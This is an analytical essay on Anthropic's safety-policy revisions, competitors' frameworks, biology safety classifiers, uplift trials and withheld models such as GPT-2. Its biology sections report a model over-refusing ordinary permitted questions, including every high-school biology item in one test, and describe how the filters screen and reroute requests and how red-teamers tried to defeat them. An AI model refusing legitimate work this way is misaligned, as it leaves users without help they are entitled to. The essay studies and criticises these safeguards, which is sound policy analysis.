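Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the 2023 promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group that has received Open Philanthropy grants, likewise describes a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

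| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with the pause commitment |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Less prescriptive tests and safeguards; full assessments every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
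| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; general pause commitment withdrawn |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic may still pause in cases the policy doesn't list |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Narrower threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research; fewer staff see the unredacted risk reports |

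Version 2.2 took effect days before Anthropic first had to meet its stricter ASL-3 security standard. The company said the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the filters, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That argument is reasonable, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic dropped the requirement because it was pointless or because it was hard to meet in time.

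Anthropic also widened the exceptions to its restrictions. In 2023 it could loosen them substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. By late 2024 it could do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world.

### What version 3.0 changed

The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest requirements are now in the second category. Anthropic still writes in the latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

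Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals that the company grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. The Risk Reports, published every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it believes their benefits justify the risk. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves important information out of its public version.

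Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risks are contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained those risks, it must wait until it matches them. Anthropic does not promise to wait if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when keeping the old pledge would have hurt it most. It says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case.

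Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials with human participants took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Second, the US government had become less interested in safety, so the government help that Anthropic had counted on was not coming. Third, one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

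Firstpost reported a shorter explanation, which Anthropic gave to Business Insider: "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Instead of withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic could have kept it on paper by defining its highest safety levels, which it had left largely undefined, in a way that made compliance easy. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have taken it, since few outsiders would have noticed.

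### Broken promise or revised plan?

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic had scaled back its safety commitments because of competition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this was oversimplified but not wrong. He reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless. In a second post, he wrote that many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions, but that he expected the new policy to have some influence on the company.

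Defenders reply that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, and the documents support this. But some critics remember employees saying the policy would change as the company learned more, which is different from making it depend on what competitors did. They argue that if Anthropic had meant the pledge to be conditional, it could have written it that way in 2023.

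The critics have the stronger argument. Everyone in the field knew in 2023 that a company that paused alone might be overtaken, so Anthropic can't have discovered this later. It did learn that governments would move slowly, which is a better excuse. But before it withdrew the pledge, it had benefited from the trust of employees and supporters who believed it, and it could not give that benefit back.

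### A second framework for state law

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for violating its own published framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is hard to violate.

Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The company says that the law defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, while its Responsible Scaling Policy uses the term in its ordinary sense, and that it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the dangers it considers most serious. In criticisms that Mowshowitz reprinted in late 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode called Anthropic the first company to create a weaker framework alongside its main one, and said that it had no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.

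In his reply, also in Mowshowitz's post, Dario Amodei defended both the compliance framework and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic's expensive safety decisions of the past year far outweighed Calvin's list. Those decisions are relevant to his sincerity, but they don't address the point about enforcement. California can fine Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but it probably can't enforce the company's stronger commitments if they appear only in the voluntary policy.

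### If a rival cuts corners

Anthropic has made its safeguards depend on its competitors, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all done by the spring of 2025.

| Framework | What a rival's conduct can change | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | It must announce the change, judge that it adds little to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
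| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it adopts its recommended safeguards may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones | General wording, without a detailed procedure |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model counts as too dangerous if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an equally capable rival model can change the answer | Part of the definition of the threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or if its rivals have strong safeguards | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision that rests largely on comparison with rivals |

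Of the four clauses, OpenAI's sets the most careful conditions for relaxing safeguards. Its requirement that the company stay more protective than a rival is weak if the rival is careless.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for one company but dangerous if every company follows it. If five companies have equally capable models, a terrorist needs only one without safeguards. Once four companies have removed theirs, the fifth protects nobody by keeping its own. But if each company reasons this way about the others, all five may remove safeguards that would have worked if everyone had kept them. Anthropic uses the same problem to argue for regulation, the usual solution. Until there is regulation, the clauses allow standards to fall to the level of the least careful company.

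Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022, but this did not prevent a race, which supports the company's doubts about acting alone. But Anthropic was then a small, little-known start-up. In 2026 it was one of the leading developers, and governments and competitors would have found a pause much harder to ignore.

### What the scorecards measure

Two studies have tried to score companies' promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept eight promises to the Biden administration. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions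 and searched for public evidence that each company had done what it said.

| | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What the frameworks commit companies to | Public evidence that companies kept their promises |
| Highest score | Anthropic, 34% | OpenAI, 83% |
| Typical score | 18% (median) | 53% (average) |
| Lowest score | Cohere, 8% | Apple, 13% |
| A weak area | Finding previously unknown risks, where most scored near zero | Protecting model weights, with an average of 17% |

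Anthropic's 34 percent was the best score in the first study, for a version of its policy that still contained the pause pledge. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could improve a great deal by adopting existing practices. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and didn't make clear who had the final decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Several measured their risks relative to competitors, which the researchers thought could let standards weaken across the industry.

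These scores are based on companies' written frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from what is written. They also acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A careful company with a vague framework would therefore score badly, and might score below a careless company with a well-drafted one.

The White House study comes closer to measuring what companies do, but it covers only what they choose to publish. Wang and colleagues used no leaks, press reports or outside analyses, and gave a zero whenever they couldn't find enough evidence. Eleven companies got zero for protecting their models' weights. Some may have poor security, but others may have good security that they don't want to describe to potential thieves. Apple had signed the commitments only five months before the study's cut-off date, which may explain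 part of its low score. The average score of 53 percent therefore doesn't mean that companies broke nearly half their promises.

The first study's team also had a stake in its method. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes better AI risk management, and their criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. They published their reasoning for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check them for bias. Wang and her colleagues worked at Brown, Harvard and Stanford.

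### Decisions that a framework changed

The clearest case is from May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The company says it developed its filters for dangerous biology questions to comply with the policy, and Amodei says competitors now use the filters' strictness to win customers. The policy gave Anthropic's staff a standard they had to meet before launching a product, though the company might have built some filters anyway, since other companies later did.

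The policy's change log also contains good, if unflattering, evidence that Anthropic was following the policy. The company lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter one had forced its teams to test often instead of improving their tests. If the policy had been only for show, nobody would have been following that rule, and Anthropic would have had no need to relax it.

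The evidence for the newer, non-binding goals is weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own biology filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal, was moderately confident from the start that it would reach it, and judged the result itself.

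A framework can also change what other organisations do. California, New York and the European Union now expect large developers to have one, and those rules remain in force even if Anthropic changes its own policy. But they mostly require companies to publish a plan and follow it, and none of them restored Anthropic's promise to pause.

The policy changed real decisions while it was in force, so withdrawing the pledge doesn't prove that it was theatre. But those decisions didn't require great sacrifice. Anthropic wrote that it had met the ASL-3 standard "at reasonable costs", and that it had not yet faced the choice between pausing and keeping up with less careful rivals. It removed the obligation before it had to make that choice. The pledge helped organise work inside the company, but it gave the public no assurance about what Anthropic would do under serious pressure. Anthropic has also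 become far richer since it withdrew the pledge, so any trust it lost cannot have cost it much money, and other companies will have noticed this.

### The threshold for automated research

The new policy had its first important test within nine months. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as met if progress is at least twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation is a plausible cause.

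Progress is twice as fast when two years of ordinary progress happen in one. If computing power and better methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive may not double the pace, because some of their work has to wait for computers.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision made clear that a constant overall pace of progress doesn't meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's reason was that it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace doesn't show. Still, the change ruled out one way of crossing the threshold just as the company was getting close to it.

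METR's outside assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already met the threshold. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range includes values above and below the threshold, so the estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic probably had.

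Anthropic changed its assessment within days, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) summarised a filing of 2 November in which the company told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, that it might rewrite the policy, and that it had noticed such accelerations in the past only after they happened. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it filed an amendment saying that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall progress, not on current models.

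The policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as on what it observes, and here the company applied the stricter reading to itself. This counts only weakly in its favour, because a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits, and some investors will see faster research as a reason to buy. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improving AI to potential investors as a competitive advantage, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

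Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. At this level, it plans to work on much stronger security, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly, and publish the results for outside review. It must delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. OpenAI says it is making good progress towards its own automated researcher, so Anthropic would find it hard to show that nobody else will soon have one. Under the 2025 version, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research would have had to wait for the required safeguards, unless Anthropic invoked its exception for cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

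According to Techkoll, the *Financial Times* reported on the eve of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November that the company had activated part of the policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement from two weeks earlier in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised to publish an account of where the company stood in relation to the policy, along with new safety and security measures, but did not promise a pause.

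## Restrictions on biology answers

Many customers have run into the biology filters that Anthropic's safety framework triggered in May 2025, though few read such frameworks. Anthropic made the filters much stricter in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of a more restricted model called Mythos 5. For a while, Fable 5 would not answer high-school exam questions about natural selection. Anthropic says the filters deny help with biological weapons to the few people who would use it. Sceptics think that the company exaggerates the danger, and that researchers funded by effective altruist donors did so first.

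### How the filters work

A classifier is a small AI system that sorts text into categories, in this case into biology that the main model may discuss and biology that it may not. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes roughly these steps:

1. Staff write a set of rules that separates dangerous requests from harmless ones.
2. They use the rules to produce training examples of both kinds, and train the classifier on them.
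3. The classifier checks customers' questions and the model's answers as they appear.
4. When it detects something on the wrong side of the line, the system hands the question to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a system in which Anthropic's researchers split the checking into two stages to save computing power. The first stage screens every exchange using very little computing power, and the second uses a larger classifier.

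Dangerous and useful biology overlap. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Wherever a company sets the threshold for blocking questions, it will block some harmless ones and answer some dangerous ones. To miss very few threats, it has to block many questions that look only slightly suspicious.

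Because malicious users are so rare, a filter can block far more harmless questions than malicious ones. Suppose that people ask one million biology questions, that ten of them are malicious, and that the filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest, or about 10,000. Even if it catches all ten malicious questions, 999 of every 1,000 questions it blocks are harmless. The table compares this filter with a looser one, again with made-up numbers.

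| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions blocked | About 10,000 (1%) | About 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Malicious questions caught | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Malicious share of blocked questions | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 110 |

The strict filter blocks 9,000 more harmless questions to stop one more malicious one. If each wrongly blocked question wastes $1 of somebody's time, the extra strictness costs $9,000. If answering the malicious question has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $1 million and the strict filter is worth it. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is $1,000 and it isn't. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth, but researchers can at least test how much AI models help.

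### The early studies and their critics

Some of the best-known early evidence came from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and co-founder of SecureBio, a non-profit that has received Open Philanthropy grants. In June 2023 he and his colleagues reported that students without scientific training had used chatbots to learn, within an hour, about possible pandemic viruses and ways to obtain them. That autumn his group ran a similar exercise comparing the ordinary version of a downloadable model with one whose safety training they had undone.

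Neither study had a comparison group that used only a search engine. In November 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, argued that the biological evidence behind a proposal to restrict open-weight models did not show chatbots to be more helpful than the internet or a textbook. He also argued that Open Philanthropy had funded much of that evidence.

He was right about the method. Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what other available tools provide, so a study that doesn't compare them can't measure it. The suspicion about donors looks weaker, because researchers with similar backing soon ran the missing comparison and reported little evidence of uplift. In January 2024 RAND, which also received Open Philanthropy money, reported that teams planning a fictional attack did not do significantly better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. The same month OpenAI, which had an obvious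 interest in a low figure, reported a test of 100 people that found a small improvement, possibly due to chance. Donors can still influence a field by choosing which dangers it studies, even if each study is honest.

These studies mostly tested planning on paper, and the models kept improving. In a small 2025 trial by Anthropic, novices with Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those of novices with only the internet. Anthropic released the model that May with its stronger safeguards switched on. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing these safeguards while its best model did not require them. Anthropic called the activation precautionary and said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protection.

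The first filters were meant to block long, detailed help with weapons, and they allowed most single facts that anyone can look up. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse.

### The trial with 153 novices

A month after the activation, a research group called Active Site began the largest public test of whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the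 internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

Participants worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), so the models gave no detectable advantage. Participants with AI did better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent) and succeeded about six days sooner. But they struggled with a task that required DNA sequences, because the models often got the sequences wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single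 AI model.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a doubling. The participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so more of them might have finished if they had had more time.

Too few people succeeded for the main result to rule out much. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether a novice could carry out a whole project alone.

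The funders' interests probably conflicted. The funders included Sentinel Bio, which makes grants to reduce biological risks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up. A biosecurity funder might have welcomed a frightening result, while an industry body might have preferred a reassuring one. Each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

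Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the trial, so the results bear directly on Anthropic's May 2025 decision. They suggest that the model, even without filters, gave novices a modest advantage at most. Anthropic was probably more cautious than it needed to be with that model, though its staff could not have known this when they released it.

### Evidence on newer models

The case for filters on Fable 5 is stronger, but outsiders can verify less of it. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift". In the October reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei mentioned "concerning results in bio uplift trials" but gave no figures. Anthropic disclosed no outside review of its biological and chemical risk assessment for the later Mythos 5.1, although it let outsiders examine a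 version of the model for some other dangers.

Computer-based tests also point to a larger effect. In one comparison, novices with AI models did about four times as well on biosecurity-related tasks as novices with only the internet. But mid-2025 models already had excellent scores on such tests, and Hong and colleagues found that the scores overstated how useful the models were in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial of 2026 models.

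In September 2026 Anthropic also published evidence of five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reported that in one case a scientist was preparing a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body.

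Anthropic banned the accounts but said it could not "assert that they intended harm". Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* noted some scepticism about the findings. The findings are weak evidence of an imminent attack, but they show that the ambiguity is real, since some of the research that could help a weapons programme looks like ordinary science.

They also show that Anthropic's concern has widened to include trained scientists as well as beginners. The company said it had given older models such as Opus 4 lighter safeguards because they could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. The results from the novices in Boston don't show how much a newer model would help a trained virologist, who already has the practical skills they lacked and can recognise a wrong answer.

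According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), none of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos models. The strict filters may have deterred such users. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that time, so the lack of cases may be weak evidence that they did.

### What the filters cost

The published refusal rates look low. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version of the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7 percent. The redesigned system of January 2026 refused 0.05 percent of requests and used less computing power.

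These are shares of all requests, most of which have nothing to do with biology. If 1 percent of requests were about biology, and the filter refused only biology requests, an overall refusal rate of 0.05 percent would mean refusing 5 percent of them. The figures also predate Fable 5, which Anthropic deliberately launched with almost all biology blocked.

seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal test from June 2026, gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions.

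| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions. The sample was small and the author was anonymous, but a gap this wide between biology and philosophy is very unlikely to be due to chance. One blocked question was about why natural selection might favour tall giraffes.

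The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that users complained of sessions stopping mid-task, and that the over-blocking became a running joke. Anthropic replied that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everone by weeks or months while it improved the filter. In August it retrained the classifier and reported that about 85 percent fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so by Anthropic's account Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

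Professionals can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved users more permissive versions of several models, including Mythos. For an earlier scheme, Anthropic said that its staff checked an applicant's organisational legitimacy and information security. A large drug company can pass such checks more easily than a small laboratory or an independent researcher, so the restrictions probably fall more heavily on the people least able to complain.

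The filters make little difference to most other scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted version of one model scored 74.6 percent on a set of scientific tasks and the less restricted version scored 75.3 percent. For protein design, however, the company gives a score only for the less restricted version, so the comparison leaves out the kind of work that the filters affect most.

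Anthropic also loses business. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, told CNBC in 2025 that the company wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life-science work to run on Claude (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A year later, Amodei noted that rivals advertise more permissive models and acknowledged that biologists joke about the filters. He called the situation "very painful" and said it particularly frustrated him as a biologist.

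### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's two main competitors, added their own safeguards within three months of May 2025. OpenAI did so in July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology although it had no definite proof that it was. It used a fast classifier to detect biological topics and a second model to judge whether an answer was dangerous. Google followed in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, after the model reached an early-warning level in the company's tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the companies made all such decisions because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

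NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some companies have also been slow to give the public AI agents that can operate specialised biological software. Effective altruism can't be the whole explanation for biology filters, because Google adopted them too and has much weaker ties to the movement than Anthropic. Even a company that cared nothing about the danger would want to avoid the lawsuits and publicity that would follow an attack.

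Anthropic differs mainly in how much it blocks. Amodei's remark suggests that its rivals are more permissive, but he didn't name any company or give refusal rates. There seems to be no public test of all three companies' current models on the same biology questions.

### Theatre or positioning?

The filters stop answers that the model would otherwise give, so they are not theatre in the sense of having no effect. Testers who tried to defeat the redesigned system found no general method of getting all eight of their target questions answered even half as fully as a model without safeguards would answer them. But blocking an answer reduces danger only if the answer would have helped and the person can't easily get it elsewhere. The trial suggests that Opus 4's answers would not have helped a novice much. Fable 5's answers probably matter more, and Anthropic says a malicious user could not get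 the same capabilities anywhere else, though that is likely to become less true as competitors catch up.

The biology filters look like a poor way to win customers. They annoy people in a market that Anthropic badly wants, and they give rivals a selling point. Anthropic may gain some goodwill from governments and cautious businesses, but it could have had most of that with the milder filters it used in 2025.

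Critics could make a better argument from Anthropic's own plans in biology. The company has built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for a biology start-up, and announced in June 2026 that it would start drug programmes. Outside scientists have to apply for access to its best models, but Anthropic's own scientists presumably don't. This is a conflict of interest, and a reason for someone other than Anthropic to check how it decides who gets access. The conflict is unlikely to explain the filters, because Anthropic said it would work on diseases that drug companies find unprofitable, and it wants those companies as customers.

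Fable 5 launched with another restriction that fits the suspicion of self-interest better. It limited the model's help with building advanced AI systems, which is what Anthropic's competitors do, and at first users could not see when it applied. Anthropic later made the restriction visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The biology filter was visible to customers from the start and lost Anthropic sales.

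A laboratory trial of current models with three groups would do most to settle whether the filters' benefits outweigh their drawbacks. One group would use only the internet, one the filtered model and one the unfiltered model. The difference between the last two would measure what the filter prevents. Hong and colleagues could not measure this because all their models ran without classifiers. If about 6.6 percent of people succeed without a model, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The total, about 960, is more than six times the number of participants in Boston, though tasks with higher success rates would require fewer people. A separate trial would have to test trained biologists, since Anthropic now worries about them too.

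In a cheaper test, an independent laboratory would put the same harmless and dangerous questions to every leading model, including those anyone can download, and publish how often each one blocks them. If other models readily gave the dangerous answers that Fable 5 withholds, Anthropic's customers would be putting up with false alarms for very little added safety.

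## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

A company can sell a model and use a filter to block some of its answers. OpenAI went further in 2019 and withheld the full version of GPT-2 from the public because it feared misuse. Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026 because the model was skilled at breaking into software.

Some of the same people were involved both times. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Tasha McCauley, another director, commented on a draft. People close to effective altruism therefore had a part in withholding GPT-2, though there is no sign that a donor asked for it.

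### GPT-2's release in stages

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and could continue almost any opening with a few paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam among the possible misuses. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

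OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release only in May, in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each. The table gives their sizes in parameters (also called weights).

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.56 billion | 100% |

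OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 annoyed many researchers. François Chollet, who created a popular machine-learning library, was among those who called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Zachary Lipton, another researcher, wrote that the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how unremarkable the technology was, IEEE Spectrum reported. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance on condition that they all wait until the same day to publish. The Next Web described this as normal for a product announcement, but it meant that many stories about a dangerous AI appeared at once.

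OpenAI gained attention by withholding GPT-2 and gave up very little money, because it had no product to sell in 2019. By the costly-signal condition, a company indifferent to the risks might have done the same. Better evidence of sincerity comes from what OpenAI's staff had written earlier. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, pointed out in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that someone who had led a long paper on malicious uses of AI now worked at OpenAI and had been heavily involved in the decision.

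### How long the delay lasted

Howard also estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. A server with eight graphics chips rented for about $5,300 a month, and ten such servers could train the model in a month for roughly $50,000. Trial and error might double that. He expected the delay to give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, which he thought was worthwhile. But he also worried that the people most likely to do serious harm, such as a foreign government that could easily spend $100,000 on propaganda, would still get the model, while small groups trying to defend against them would not.

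His estimate was about right. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model five times as large. None of the groups had yet published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to release his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two recent master's students at Brown University published theirs before the end of the month. They had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided, according to Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues in *OpenGPT-2*.

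OpenAI's decision therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. The last three months of the delay can't have protected people much, since a similar model was already free to download. Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, told MIT Technology Review for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the delay had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had prevented copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models.

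### What OpenAI found about misuse

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. In the final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described people talking about misusing GPT-2, mostly with little technical understanding, but found nobody writing the code to do it. They thought media coverage had prompted this talk, which had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's warning may itself have given some people the idea of misusing the model.

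Outside researchers showed that misuse was possible. A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Cornell researchers had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's articles out of ten. The half-size model scored 6.72 and the full one 6.91. OpenAI had released the half-size model by August, so the model it was still withholding was only slightly more convincing.

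When OpenAI published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing, and several governments had experimented with the model. But Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled people was not as immediate as they had thought. Judging by the evidence it published, OpenAI had probably overestimated the near-term danger of GPT-2.

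Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release of such an easily copied model had not been very useful in itself but might set a precedent. Clark defended it on similar grounds, saying that anyone who hoped to handle much more powerful AI well would need past examples to learn from, and that OpenAI was creating one.

### Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic had Mythos-class models by February 2026, according to Dario Amodei's October reply to Nathan Calvin. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, Anthropic gave access to members of a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software could also use the model. Many partners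 had already had it for several weeks.

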